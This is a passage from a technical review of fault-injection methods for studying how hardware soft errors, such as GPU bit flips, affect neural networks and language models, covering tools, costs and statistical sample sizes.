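*Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors*, by Duo Chai and colleagues, uses the strict criterion, counting any changed token as silent corruption. The researchers used NVBitFI, which flips bits in the registers of individual instructions while a program runs on a real GPU, here an NVIDIA A100. They tested two sizes each of GPT2, Llama3.2 and Qwen3, from 124 million to 3.2 billion parameters. The main experiments had 3,000 to 5,000 runs per model, and the tests of particular instruction types and bit positions had 500 runs for each.

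With one fault per run, an average of 21.7 per cent of runs ended in silent corruption or a detected error. With eight faults it was 85.6 per cent. Chai and colleagues attribute the rise to accumulating errors, but it is about what one would expect if each fault had its own separate chance of doing harm:

1 − (1 − 0.217)⁸ ≈ 0.86

So these averages provide no evidence that faults become more dangerous in combination. Eight independent particle strikes are also extremely unlikely to hit one short run, so the single-fault figure is more useful.

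**Instruction type.** Computation instructions made up 71.8 per cent of those executed, on average. The most common ones, including floating-point addition and the tensor cores' matrix multiplication, were among the least vulnerable. Shifts, logic operations and address calculations were much more vulnerable but rare. Faults in integer instructions mostly caused detected errors, because programs use these instructions to calculate memory addresses, and a wrong address often leads to an illegal access. Floating-point instructions accounted for 59 per cent of the silent corruption. The researchers traced 200 cases of silent corruption and attributed 89 per cent to wrong numbers and 11 per cent to wrong addresses. In one case, a flipped bit changed a value from about 0.2 to 6.8 × 10³⁷.

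The rate of silent corruption depended heavily on which bit was flipped. It was less than 1 per cent for bits 0 to 12 of a register and between 0.3 and 1.15 per cent for bits 16 to 28. For bit 30, the top exponent bit of an FP32 number, it reached 23.4 per cent on GPT2 and 24.2 per cent on Llama3.2. The sign bit next to it was far less sensitive. The rate of detected errors varied much less with position and was mostly between 10 and 33 per cent. Most of the 21.7 per cent must therefore have been crashes and other detected errors, not silently wrong text.

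The final layer, which turns the model's internal values into a score for every possible token, was the most vulnerable part of the network in all six models. In the smaller Qwen3 model, more than 18 per cent of errors in this layer's output changed the model's output. For the normalisation layers, which rescale values to a standard range, the figure was generally below 2 per cent. Unlike the 21.7 per cent above, these percentages are shares of only the runs in which the component's own output was wrong, so they leave out faults that the hardware or software had already masked.

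The larger model in each family had a lower combined share of silent corruption and detected errors. But in the component-level analysis, the larger Llama3.2 model was 14.6 per cent more vulnerable than the smaller one, while the larger GPT2 and Qwen3 models were over 40 per cent less vulnerable. Size also had no consistent effect across tasks, although all three larger models were less reliable on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

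The models withstood faults relatively well on GSM8K, where some still gave the right answer in about 60 per cent of runs with eight faults. They did worst on WikiText-2, which tests text prediction, and XSum, which tests summarisation. On WikiText-2, GPT2's share of correct runs fell from 68.6 per cent to below 10 per cent as the number of faults increased. Chai and colleagues conclude that language modelling and long text generation are more fragile than reasoning. However, runs were too slow for them to test whole datasets, so they used individual questions that a model reliably answered correctly without faults, and a single passage of text for tasks scored by perplexity or ROUGE. With so few inputs, it is hard to separate the effect of the task from the effect of the particular question or passage.

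### A larger study of language models

Sun and colleagues ran more than 13 million injections in about 4,800 GPU hours. They used software to corrupt the network's numbers rather than individual instructions. For a computational fault, they flipped one or two bits in a layer's output. For a memory fault, they flipped two bits in a weight and left the error in place for one entire inference, the process of producing an answer. Their three main models had 7 or 8 billion parameters, and the inputs came from nine datasets, with up to 100 from each.

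For multiple-choice and mathematics questions, the researchers counted silent corruption only if the final answer was wrong. Since a model also makes mistakes without faults, they divided its score with faults by its score without them. On average, the score fell by 2.28 per cent. The largest fall was 13.09 per cent, for Qwen2.5-7B on GSM8K with memory faults. On TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, computational faults improved the score, which can happen when a fault changes a wrong answer to a right one.

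Faults reduced performance more on tasks that required the model to write text than on multiple-choice questions, by an average of 3.2 per cent against 1.65 per cent. In a multiple-choice question, a small error often leaves the highest-scoring option unchanged. In generated text, a wrong token becomes part of the input for every later token. In one example, a plus sign became a minus sign in the second step of a calculation, and the model carried the mistake through to its final answer.

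Vulnerability also depended on the number format, with BF16 the most vulnerable of the three floating-point formats and FP16 the least. Compressing the weights to 4 or 8 bits kept the scores close to their fault-free level, because no bit flip could turn a compressed weight into an enormous number.

Memory faults were worse than computational faults throughout. A wrong weight stays wrong for every token, while a computational fault happens once and a normalisation layer may contain it. Sun and colleagues conclude that designers could gain more by protecting memory than by concentrating on computational errors. That also depends on how often each kind of fault occurs, not just on the probability of a bad outcome once it has occurred. The researchers chose to flip two bits because ECC cannot correct a two-bit error, but a GPU with ordinary ECC would normally still report it, so the result would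 be a detected error instead of silent corruption.

### Where the two studies agree and differ

| | Chai and colleagues | Sun and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Fault | Bit flips in an instruction's registers | Bit flips in a layer's output or a weight |
| Silent corruption | Any changed token | Wrong final answer, or a lower score |
| Most harmful bit | Top exponent bit | Top exponent bit |
| Effect of model size | Larger models less vulnerable overall, mixed results by task | No clear effect from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters |
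| GSM8K | Relatively robust | The most vulnerable task |

The agreement about the top exponent bit is the most convincing result, because the two groups used different tools, models and criteria. Both also found that normalisation layers limit the damage.

The studies may disagree about GSM8K largely because they injected different kinds of faults. Sun and colleagues measured their largest losses on GSM8K with wrong weights, which stay wrong while the model works through the whole problem. When they injected computational faults only while the model was writing out its reasoning, final-answer accuracy hardly changed, because the model could sometimes recover from a wrong token. Chai and colleagues injected only one-off faults, and their results also include many crashes, which ruin a run on any task and so tend to make tasks look more alike.

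The effect of a fault also depends on when it occurs. *Not All Errors Are Equal* reports that faults do more harm while the model is processing the prompt or producing its first token than later on. Sun and colleagues injected computational faults at a random step of text generation. An average over random steps depends on the length of the answers, because longer answers have more of the later, less sensitive steps.

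### Why percentages from two programs may not be comparable

Researchers often compare a program with a protected version of itself, which usually takes more time or memory. Schirmeier and colleagues use a tiny program to show why this difference makes percentages misleading. The program stores the two letters of "Hi" in memory and then prints them. It takes eight clock cycles and uses 16 bits of memory, so there are 8 × 16 = 128 possible single-bit faults. Of these, 48 (37.5 per cent) spoil the output.

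They then "protect" the program by adding four do-nothing instructions at the start. It now takes 12 cycles, so there are 12 × 16 = 192 possible faults. The extra 64 are harmless because the program has not yet stored either letter. The same 48 faults still spoil the output, but they are now 25 per cent of the total. The program looks more resilient, although every run is as likely to fail as before.

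The remedy is to compare numbers of failures instead of percentages. If a campaign samples N faults from a fault space of size w and F of them cause a failure, the estimated number of harmful faults is

w × F / N

where w is the run time in cycles multiplied by the memory in bits. A larger w raises the chance that a fault hits the run in the first place, and the percentage F/N leaves this out.

The pitfall can reverse a conclusion. Schirmeier and colleagues re-examined their own earlier protection scheme on a test program called SYNC2. The scheme made each run nearly six times as likely to fail, even though it raised the share of harmless faults from 87.07 to 98.76 per cent. The protected program took 32 times as long and used almost twice as much memory, so the number of harmful faults rose from about 86 million to 502 million.

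The same caution applies to Chai and colleagues' finding that larger models are less vulnerable. GPT2-large has about six times as many parameters as GPT2 and needs far more computation for each token. A lower probability of harm per fault does not make its answers more reliable if many more faults can occur while it produces them.

Counting failures per answer can also rank systems differently from counting them per hour. Sun and colleagues found that letting a model write out its reasoning made it more resilient to faults. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a direct answer takes one second and a fault has a 10 per cent chance of spoiling it, while a reasoned answer takes ten seconds and the chance is 2 per cent. At one fault per million seconds, faults spoil 0.1 of every million direct answers and 0.2 of every million reasoned ones. With reasoning, the model fails a fifth as often per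 hour but twice as often per answer, because it produces only a tenth as many answers in that hour.

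## Where in the system are faults injected, and what does each choice cost?

An experimenter can inject faults at several levels of abstraction: a number in the network's software, a register in a working GPU, a bit in a simulated chip, or the silicon itself. Experiments closer to the hardware capture more of the ways circuits mask or spread a fault, but each run takes more time or money. A calculation that takes a fraction of a second on a GPU can take hours in a detailed simulation.

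### Corrupting numbers in the framework

Most researchers build and run neural networks in a software framework such as PyTorch or TensorFlow, and the fastest injectors work inside it. *PyTorchFI* (Mahmoud, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2020) describes one for PyTorch. The tool corrupts a weight by overwriting it before the network runs, which adds nothing to the run time. Activations don't exist until the network computes them, so the tool corrupts them with a hook, a function that PyTorch calls whenever a layer finishes. The hook changes the chosen value in the layer's output, and the network continues. The user chooses which value to change and how, such as by flipping one bit or replacing the value with zero or a random number.

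Mahmoud and colleagues injected faults through PyTorch hooks after considering two other designs. Adding a layer after every convolution would have meant altering each network, and changing PyTorch itself might have required separate versions for different processors. With hooks, an injection changed the time for one inference by less than 10 milliseconds, when most inferences took under 0.2 seconds. This made it practical to run more than 107 million injections into six image classifiers with 8-bit activations. A little under 1 per cent of the injections changed the top-ranked class.

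Injection was much slower in TensorFlow, which at the time did not let users change a network's graph of operations after building it. *TensorFI* (Chen, Narayanan and colleagues, 2020) therefore copies the whole graph, using operations rewritten in Python that can corrupt their own outputs. The original graph stays intact, but the copy lacks TensorFlow's optimised code. Across 11 programs, turning on injection added 21 to 131 times the run time with it off, and 77 times on average. Fifty predictions by the image classifier ResNet-18 took 2.7 seconds in plain TensorFlow and 300 seconds with injection. Even so, a typical experiment of 10,000 faults took only three or four hours.

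*MRFI* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) also uses PyTorch's hooks. In its speed test, a GPU run took 86.83 seconds without faults and 87.94 seconds with them. The tool can record every layer's output and compare it with the golden run. Its results suggest that the number of changed values is a poor guide to the harm. In one experiment, flipping a bit in the first layer of the classifier VGG-11 changed nearly all the activations in the last layers. Yet over 10,000 images, the network's accuracy stayed at 76.49 per cent when the flipped bit was in an activation, and fell only to 76.34 per cent when it was in a weight.

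*Large-Scale Application of Fault Injection into PyTorch Models* (Gräfe, Sha and colleagues, 2023) extends PyTorchFI for longer campaigns with a tool that generates all the faults in advance and saves them for reuse on other versions of the network.

The main weakness of all these tools is that a framework exposes only the finished output of each operation. A real fault occurs while the chip is computing that output, and one wrong register can corrupt many values in it. Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge that their tool cannot capture register faults directly. Users can imitate such a fault by corrupting several neurons together, but they have to know which neurons share the register. Framework tools also miss most crashes, because they corrupt the network's data, not the memory addresses the program uses to find it.

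### Corrupting instructions on a real GPU

A GPU program consists of kernels, functions that many threads run in parallel. *NVBitFI*, a paper from NVIDIA, describes a tool that adds its own code to selected kernels while the program runs, so users do not need the source code. A campaign starts with a profiling run, which counts the instructions the program executes. In each later run, the tool flips a bit in a register used by one of those instructions.

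Because the program runs on a real GPU with its normal software, it can crash as it would in service, and researchers can use the system's error logs to help work out why. *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors* attributes more than 90 per cent of the detected errors in its language models to five causes, including out-of-range or misaligned memory addresses and references to registers outside the permitted range.

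NVBitFI injects faults only into the registers that a program's instructions use. It cannot place a fault in a cache or a scheduler, or halfway through a tensor core's calculation. It also leaves out faults in idle registers, which are harmless but make up some of the faults in a real chip.

Aiming NVBitFI at a particular layer is also awkward, because the tool works with kernels and has no record of the network's layers. *TensorDynamic* (Jia, Chung and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who wants to hit layer 4 in batch 2. If the relevant kernel runs 50 times per batch, the user has to calculate that the target is run 2 × 50 + 4 = 104 of that kernel. Changing the batch size or the model can make that number wrong.

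Jia and colleagues' own tool lets users restrict faults to the kernels of a chosen layer. It profiles the program and injects the faults in the same run, and it can inject many faults at once, so users don't have to repeat the whole inference for each one. Faults in different images of a batch still count as separate experiments, since the network classifies each image independently. But faults in several layers combine, so users can't attribute the outcome to any one of them. The faster mode injects faults into whichever threads reach the instruction first. Jia and colleagues argue that this selection is effectively random because GPU scheduling is unpredictable, but unpredictable scheduling does not make every thread equally likely to be chosen.

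Fault-injection campaigns on large models take a lot of compute, even on real hardware. The main experiments in *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors* took about 1,750 GPU hours, or 73 days on a single GPU, although the largest model had only 3.2 billion parameters.

### Simulating the microarchitecture

A chip's microarchitecture is the arrangement of its caches, register files and pipelines. A microarchitectural simulator runs a program one clock cycle at a time and tracks the contents of each structure, without modelling individual logic gates. The experimenter can flip bits in caches, which instruction-level tools cannot reach, and see how the fault spreads.

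Yang, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024), in *GPU Reliability Assessment*, used an injector called gpuFI-4 to corrupt register files, shared memory and three kinds of cache in a simulated NVIDIA GPU. The simulator creates registers only when threads need them, so there are no idle registers for a fault to hit. This would exaggerate the vulnerability of the register file, so they correct for it with a factor for the share of the file in use:

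AVF = share of injected faults that do harm × (register bits per thread × number of threads) / (bits in the whole register file)

For example, if 8 per cent of the injected faults do harm and the threads occupy a quarter of the register file, the file's architectural vulnerability factor (AVF) is 2 per cent.

The simulations for 11 programs, none of them a language model, took 1,258 machine days on a single processor core. The same study's NVBitFI experiments took 10 machine days. Part of this 126-fold difference is probably because the simulator campaign needed more injections to test each of the five structures separately. The simulations run well in parallel, and a server with 96 similar cores could finish them in about 13 days.

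These simulations still leave out a lot. Yang and colleagues could inject faults into storage but not the arithmetic circuits, and the simulator only approximates NVIDIA's design.

### Simulating registers and gates

A register-transfer level (RTL) description specifies every register in a chip and the logic that calculates its next value. Designers write it before manufacture, and a simulator can use it to recalculate the registers every clock cycle. The experimenter can flip any bit of any register at a chosen cycle and then watch every signal. A gate-level description also breaks the logic into individual gates, so a fault can start inside a multiplier and not just in the register that receives its result.

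This detail makes simulation very slow. Ruospo and colleagues report that one inference by a seven-layer network can take about 25 minutes. At that speed, 10,000 injections run one after another would take about 174 days. In *ENFOR-SA*, Tonetto, Traiola and colleagues (2026) simulated a complete chip with a processor and an accelerator. Simulating just the first layer of the image classifier ResNet-50 took between 29 minutes and 6 hours 21 minutes, depending on the accelerator's size. The gate-level campaign by Tung and colleagues used more than three million simulator hours on 63 small test programs.

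Most researchers could not run such a campaign on a current commercial GPU even if they had the computing time. The RTL is the chip's blueprint, and manufacturers keep it secret because a competitor could use it to copy years of design work. They usually keep the microarchitecture of their newest GPUs secret too. According to *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors*, this restricts GPU simulators to old architectures, while instruction-level tools work on recent GPUs because the instruction sets are usually available.

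Academic RTL studies therefore use open designs or ones the researchers built themselves. A popular choice is Gemmini, an open-source accelerator based on a systolic array. A systolic array is a grid of small processing elements that each multiply two numbers, add the product to a sum and pass data to their neighbours. Google's TPUs also contain systolic arrays, so the basic structure is realistic. But a GPU has many other parts, such as the schedulers that manage its threads, so a vulnerability measured in Gemmini's registers does not carry over directly to an NVIDIA chip.

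### What register-level visibility reveals

Jonckers, Vinck and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of Single Event Induced Bit Faults in a Deep Neural Network*, used RTL simulation to find out which registers in a systolic array most need protection. Their accelerator stores weights and activations as 8-bit whole numbers but adds up the products in 32-bit registers, to leave room for large sums. At the foot of each column, an accumulator collects the partial sums. The next stage shrinks the total back to 8 bits:

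y = clip(round((b + Σ a·w) / 2^S))

Here a and w are the activations and weights, b is a constant called the bias, S is a fixed scaling setting, and "clip" replaces any value outside −128 to 127 with the nearer limit.

Suppose S is 8 and the finished sum is 5,120, so the output is 20. If any of the lowest seven bits of the sum flips, the output is still 20 because rounding removes the difference. But flipping any of the top 17 bits changes the output to 127 or −128. A flipped bit in an 8-bit weight does less damage to a single output because it changes only one product in the sum. With the same scaling, it can change the output by at most 64.

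For each run, the simulator flipped one bit of a random register at a random cycle and compared the network's output with the golden run. Jonckers and colleagues tested three small networks, chosen partly to keep the simulation time manageable. The accumulators were the most sensitive registers, and the share of their faults that changed the classification depended heavily on the network:

| Network | Task | Accuracy without faults | Highest share of accumulator faults that changed the class |
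|---|---|---|---|
| Three fully connected layers | Handwritten digits | 96.9% | about 25% |
| LeNet, a small convolutional network | Handwritten digits | 98.6% | about 2.5% |
| LeNet, adapted for colour | Small photographs | 70.8% | about 30% |

The 8-bit registers in the array contributed little. Jonckers and colleagues say the accumulators are so vulnerable because they hold large numbers and hold them for a long time while the sums build up. The registers used for pooling, which keep the largest of several neighbouring values, also hold data for a long time but are only 8 bits wide. When LeNet classified handwritten digits, almost 18 per cent of faults in the pooling registers of a 2 × 2 array changed the output scores, but hardly any changed the predicted class.

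An injector in PyTorch could not distinguish these registers, because it could access only the 8-bit output after rounding and clipping. With the register-level results, a designer could protect the 32-bit registers and leave most of the others unprotected. But an 8 × 8 array has 64 processing elements and only eight column accumulators, so the accumulators may receive few of the faults.

The differences between networks are harder to interpret. Jonckers and colleagues suggest that LeNet did worse on photographs because it was less accurate on them, and a network that is less certain of its answer has less margin for error. This is plausible, but the task and the accuracy changed together, so the experiment cannot separate their effects.

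### Emulation on reconfigurable chips

A field-programmable gate array (FPGA) is a chip whose circuits engineers can rearrange after manufacture by loading a file into its configuration memory. They can load an accelerator's RTL design and run it as hardware, which is normally much faster than simulation. They then inject faults into the accelerator's registers and memory cells, or into the configuration memory.

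The choice between these targets affects which faults the experiment represents. A flipped register bit corrupts data, much as it would in an ordinary chip. A flipped configuration bit can change the circuit itself, for example by disconnecting a wire, and the change lasts until somebody reloads the configuration. Configuration faults are realistic for a product that contains an FPGA, such as a satellite's image processor, but not for a GPU, whose circuits are fixed. FireNN, a tool described by Ruospo and colleagues, flips random configuration bits belonging to chosen parts of a network.

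FPGA boards cost money, but researchers can reuse them and run several at once. Ruospo and colleagues warn, however, that running a campaign in parallel may give unrealistic results. They cite tests on 16 FPGAs of one model and 10 of another, in which the effects of injected faults varied from device to device and with temperature. Internal signals are also harder to observe on an FPGA than in simulation, because engineers have to build extra circuits to bring out each signal they want to record.

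### Particle beams

In a beam test, researchers place a working chip in front of a particle source and run the network repeatedly, comparing each output with the correct one. The beam is far more intense than natural radiation, so a short test can stand in for many years of normal exposure. The researchers count the wrong outputs and divide by the fluence, the number of particles that have passed through each square centimetre. This gives the chip's cross-section, which they multiply by the natural particle flux to get a failure rate:

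cross-section = wrong outputs / fluence

failures per hour = cross-section × natural flux

If a chip gives 50 wrong outputs after 100 billion neutrons per square centimetre, its cross-section is 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ square centimetres. At sea level in New York, a common reference point, about 13 high-energy neutrons cross each square centimetre per hour. The chip would fail there 6.5 times per billion hours (6.5 FIT).

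A beam therefore measures a failure rate directly, whereas other injection methods give only the probability of harm once a fault has occurred. It can also hit every exposed part of the chip, including parts the manufacturer has never documented, and nobody has to choose a fault model. Ruospo and colleagues rate it the most precise of the methods they compare. The result depends on using the right particles. Most studies of neural networks use neutrons like those in the atmosphere, while a test for space might need protons or heavy ions. Jonckers and colleagues cite proton tests showing that two commercial accelerators, Intel's Myriad X and Google's Edge TPU, were suitable only for short missions in low Earth orbit.

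The main limitation of beam tests is that researchers see the wrong answer but usually not which register the particle hit or how the error spread, because few of a chip's internal signals are accessible from outside. For this reason, Jonckers and colleagues used simulation to decide what to protect. Researchers can narrow the possibilities by irradiating a separate component, such as the memory chip that holds the weights. Beam tests also require a finished chip and don't reproduce defects from manufacturing or gradual wear.

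Ruospo and colleagues also rate beam tests the most expensive, because researchers must pay for time at an irradiation facility and build a special test setup, and they often can't reuse the irradiated chips.

### Cross-layer injection

Cross-layer injection simulates in detail only the part of the calculation between a transient fault and the layer's output. Ordinary software can handle the rest, because it computes the same numbers as the chip before the fault and can work out the error's remaining effects once it reaches that output. Tonetto and colleagues built ENFOR-SA to do this for systolic arrays.

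Before the campaign, the program generates the RTL for a complete chip containing Gemmini, extracts the grid of processing elements and compiles it into a fast simulator. It does this only once for each hardware configuration. Each injection then works as follows:

1. PyTorch runs the network normally until it reaches the layer chosen for the fault.
2. The program rewrites the layer's calculation as a matrix multiplication, if it is a convolution, and takes out one small block of activations and the matching block of weights. In the main experiments the array has 8 × 8 processing elements.
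3. The simulator multiplies these blocks cycle by cycle and flips one bit in a chosen register at a chosen cycle.
4. The program writes the array's result, which may now contain several wrong numbers or none, back into the layer's output in PyTorch. Ordinary software computes the rest of the output.
5. PyTorch runs the remaining layers, and the program compares the final label with the label from the golden run.

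The third step uses a trick to speed up the simulation. In a systolic array, data move from one register to the next at each tick. The simulator updates the chain of registers from the far end, copying register 2 into register 3 before it copies register 1 into register 2. To corrupt register 3, the program changes register 2 just before the update. Register 3 receives the wrong value, and the copy from register 1 immediately overwrites register 2 with the correct one.

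An older open-source tool, HDFIT, instead adds injection code to every assignment in the hardware description. An 8 × 8 array has 632 assignments, and the simulator executes the extra code for all of them at every cycle, even though only one contains a fault. On average, ENFOR-SA simulated a layer of ResNet-50 about twice as fast as HDFIT. When Tonetto and colleagues injected the same faults with both tools, the output matrices were identical. This confirms that ENFOR-SA's shortcut reproduces RTL simulation, but it doesn't show that the RTL model behaves like a manufactured chip under radiation.

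Tonetto and colleagues measured ENFOR-SA's speed while injecting nearly 42 million faults into ten image classifiers, including four with more than 80 per cent accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. ENFOR-SA was 1.3 to 14.7 per cent slower than corrupting the numbers directly in software, and 6 per cent slower on average. Larger networks generally slowed less, and the total time for all ten rose by less than 4 per cent, from about 96 hours to 99.

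The study also reports an average speedup of 569 times over simulating the whole chip, measured across five array sizes on only the first layer of ResNet-50. For the 8 × 8 array, the time fell from 1 hour 16 minutes to 5.9 seconds. The speedup ranged from 1,156 times for the smallest array to 199 times for the largest, which takes up more of the chip and so leaves less to omit. Both simulations ran the entire layer at RTL, so the speedup comes from leaving out the processor, memories and other parts of the chip. It excludes any saving from running most of the layer in PyTorch.

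**Accuracy.** Software injection changed the network's label in 2.98 per cent of trials on average, compared with 0.55 per cent for ENFOR-SA. Tonetto and colleagues attribute the difference to faults that the array masks before they reach the software.

The detailed simulation also includes control signals that have no equivalent in PyTorch. Each processing element has a "valid" signal that makes it multiply. If a fault switches this signal off for one cycle, the element leaves one product out of its sum. Another signal, "propagate", makes an element replace its sum with that of the element above. A fault that wrongly turns it on also travels down the column, corrupting the elements below, so the upper rows are the most critical. A designer with a limited budget could protect this signal in those rows first.

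Other tools involve different compromises. SiFI-AI also limits RTL simulation to the part of the calculation that contains the fault, but users must annotate the hardware description for every fault location. Saca-FI simulates the microarchitecture of a systolic array but omits pipeline registers and control signals. SAFFIRA replaces the RTL with equations for how data move through the array, which makes it much faster but misses faults in control circuits and wiring. FIdelity, which combines design information with software injection, substitutes random numbers for the exact wrong values that some control faults produce. LLTFI corrupts instructions in a compiler's internal code and does not model the accelerator, yet Tonetto and colleagues cite an average slowdown of 68 per cent for it.

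ENFOR-SA covers only the processing elements, so it cannot represent a fault in the accelerator's buffers or in the circuits that fetch data. It also handles only transient faults. A permanent fault would affect nearly every block that passes through the defective element, so the program would have to simulate nearly all of them in detail and lose much of its speed advantage.

### The measured costs

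| Level | Experiment | Measured cost | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework | PyTorchFI, one inference | Less than 10 ms added | Mahmoud and colleagues |
| Framework | MRFI, one GPU test | 87.94 s, against 86.83 s without faults | Huang and colleagues |
| Framework | TensorFI, 10,000 faults | Usually 3–4 hours | Chen and colleagues |
| Compiler code | LLTFI | 68% slower on average, 117% at most | Tonetto and colleagues |
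| GPU instructions | NVBitFI, 11 general programs | 10 machine days | Yang and colleagues |
| GPU instructions | NVBitFI, six language models | About 1,750 GPU hours | *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors* |
| Microarchitecture | gpuFI-4, the same 11 programs | 1,258 single-core machine days | Yang and colleagues |
| Hardware simulation | One inference, seven-layer network | About 25 minutes | Ruospo and colleagues |
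| RTL, whole chip | First layer of ResNet-50 | 29 minutes to 6 h 21 min | Tonetto and colleagues |
| RTL, array only | HDFIT, the same layer | 9.5 to 32.7 s | Tonetto and colleagues |
| RTL, array only | ENFOR-SA, the same layer | 3.8 to 19.8 s | Tonetto and colleagues |
| Cross-layer | ENFOR-SA, ten image classifiers | 6% slower than software injection on average | Tonetto and colleagues |
| Gate level | 63 small GPU programs | More than 3 million simulator hours | Tung and colleagues |

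FPGA emulation and beam tests are missing because Ruospo and colleagues rate the cost and speed of these methods from low to very high, without giving times.

The experiments used different programs, machines and numbers of faults, so the most reliable comparisons are between rows from the same study. General estimates also vary with what they include. Huang and colleagues say hardware-level methods, in which they include instruction-level injection on real GPUs, often take tens to thousands of times the normal run time. Mahmoud and colleagues cite a speed gap of four to six orders of magnitude between high-level error models and low-level implementations. At the low end, a factor of 10,000, a campaign that takes one hour in PyTorch would take more than a year with a low-level implementation.

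## How many injections does a valid estimate need?

A random sample of about 16,600 faults is enough to estimate the share of harmful faults in a network to within one percentage point at 99 per cent confidence, whether the network is a small image classifier or a language model with billions of weights. But researchers need many more injections if they want the same precision for every layer and bit, or if the failures they are studying are rare. Even a very large campaign can give a misleading estimate if all its runs use the same few inputs.

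### The sample-size formula

Researchers injected random samples of faults long before they agreed on how to choose the sample size. In *Statistical Fault Injection*, Leveugle, Calvez and colleagues (2009) complained that published articles never quantified the confidence in their results, and showed how to do so. Many later studies of neural networks use their formula.

Suppose the fault space contains N faults and a share p of them are harmful, meaning that they cause whatever outcome the researchers count, such as a changed label. The researchers inject n different faults, chosen at random, and take the harmful share of this sample as their estimate of p. Another sample would give a slightly different estimate. The standard deviation of these estimates, a measure of how widely they scatter around p, is

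√(p(1 − p) / n) × √((N − n) / (N − 1))

The first factor shrinks as the sample grows. The second corrects for researchers never drawing the same fault twice. It is close to 1 when the sample is a small part of the fault space, and it falls to 0 when n = N, because a campaign that tests every fault has no sampling error.

For a large sample, the estimates follow a bell curve around p. About 95 per cent of them lie within 1.96 standard deviations of p, and 99 per cent within 2.576. This multiplier is called z, and the error margin e is

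e = z × √(p(1 − p) / n) × √((N − n) / (N − 1))

Squaring both sides and solving for n gives the formula:

n = N / (1 + e²(N − 1) / (z² p(1 − p)))

The right side of the formula contains p, which is the value the campaign is meant to find. The usual solution is to set p to 0.5, as a worst case rather than a prediction that half of the faults will do harm. The product p(1 − p) is largest at that value, where it equals 0.25, so this choice gives the largest sample and the margin holds whatever the true value of p is.

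For example, Bires, Traiola and colleagues (2026), in *TreeFI*, study a small image classifier called ResNet8. Its activations have 9,437,184 possible single-bit faults, 32 for each of 294,912 values. For a margin of one percentage point (e = 0.01) at 99 per cent confidence,

z² p(1 − p) = 2.576² × 0.25 ≈ 1.659
e²(N − 1) = 0.0001 × 9,437,183 ≈ 943.7
n = 9,437,184 / (1 + 943.7 / 1.659) ≈ 16,560

This sample is less than 0.2 per cent of the faults. Once the fault space is much larger than the sample, its size hardly affects the number of injections needed. A language model with 128 billion possible weight faults needs about 16,590 injections for the same margin of error, which takes less than five hours at one second per run.

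### One figure for the network, or one for every bit

A sample large enough for the whole network can be far too small for its parts. *Assessing Convolutional Neural Networks Reliability through Statistical Fault Injections* (Ruospo, Gavarini and colleagues, 2023) calculates how many injections are needed to answer different questions about ResNet-20, an image classifier with 20 layers. It considers stuck-at faults in the weights, with two possible faults for each bit, and keeps the margin of error at one percentage point and the confidence at 99 per cent throughout.

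| What the campaign estimates | Injections needed |
|---|---|
| One figure for the whole network | 16,625 |
| One figure for each layer | 307,650 |
| One figure for each bit position in each layer | 4,885,760 |
| Every possible fault | 17,174,144 |

The network-wide sample includes only 27 faults from the first layer, so the estimate for that layer is 3.7 per cent if one of them is harmful and zero if none is. Reaching the one-point margin for each bit position in this layer takes 821 of the 864 possible injections, so sampling saves almost no work there.

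Ruospo, Gavarini and colleagues blame the formula's assumption that every injection has the same probability of doing harm, since some layers and bits are much more vulnerable than others. But if researchers draw faults at random from the whole list, each draw has the same probability p of picking a harmful one, however unevenly the harmful faults are spread. The overall estimate is therefore sound, as they accept.

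Too small a sample can hide weaknesses in parts of a network. *Evaluating Single Event Upsets in Deep Neural Networks for Semantic Segmentation* (Gutiérrez-Zaballa, Basterretxea and Echanobe, 2024) describes an earlier study of U-Net, a network that labels every pixel of an image. In that study, badly specified statistical campaigns failed to reveal the network's sensitive parameters.

Reaching the one-point margin for every combination of layer and bit in ResNet8's activations takes 740,354 injections, about 45 times as many as the single overall figure requires. That is even with data-aware sampling, which uses smaller samples for bits that are unlikely to matter. Setting p to 0.5 for every combination would take more than two million injections, by a rough calculation.

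When a study makes hundreds of estimates, some are also likely to be wrong. ResNet-20 has 20 × 32 = 640 combinations of layer and bit. If each estimate has a 1 per cent chance of being off by more than its margin of error, about six will be. Setting p to 0.5 makes such errors rarer, because the samples are then larger than necessary for most bits.

### What common run counts buy

Researchers often choose a convenient number of runs instead of calculating one. The formula then shows what margin they have bought. These are the worst-case margins, with p = 0.5 and a fault space much larger than the sample:

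| Runs | Margin at 95% confidence | Margin at 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | ±4.4 points | ±5.8 points |
| 1,000 | ±3.1 points | ±4.1 points |
| 4,000 | ±1.5 points | ±2.0 points |
| 10,000 | ±1.0 point | ±1.3 points |
| 1,000,000 | ±0.1 points | ±0.1 points |

Halving the margin of error takes four times as many runs. Comparing two networks is harder than measuring one, because both estimates vary. With 4,000 separate runs for each network, the margin on the difference between them can be as large as 2.2 points at 95 per cent confidence. Researchers who compare a network with a protected version of itself can usually get a smaller margin by injecting the same faults into both.

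*Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors* used 4,000 runs per model for its overview of crashes and silent corruption, and 500 for each bit position. Each of the 4,000 runs had between one and eight faults. If the researchers divided the runs equally, each number of faults had only 500 runs per model, and a single model's rate of about 21.7 per cent would have a margin of ±3.6 points.

The study's most striking result holds despite this uncertainty. The 24.2 per cent rate of silent corruption for bit 30 on Llama3.2 has a margin of about ±3.8 points, far smaller than the gap between this rate and the rate for the low-order bits. But the study's reported ratio of 95.8 between the two rates is much too precise. It implies a low-order rate of about 0.25 per cent. If that is an average over the four low-order positions tested on one model, it is based on five failures in 2,000 runs. The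 true low-order rate could then plausibly be anywhere from 0.08 to 0.58 per cent, and the ratio anywhere from about 40 to 300.

### Rare failures

A margin of error in percentage points is not much use when the failure rate is a small fraction of a point. In *An Effective Iterative Statistical Fault Injection Methodology for Deep Neural Networks*, Ruospo, Sonza Reorda and colleagues give the example of a 0.16 per cent estimate with a margin of ±5 points. The true rate could be anything from zero to 5.16 per cent, and the upper end is more than 30 times the estimate.

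Seeing no failures at all does not prove that the rate is zero. If the true probability is p, the chance that n independent runs all go well is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the largest p that is still plausible at 95 per cent confidence, set this chance to 0.05:

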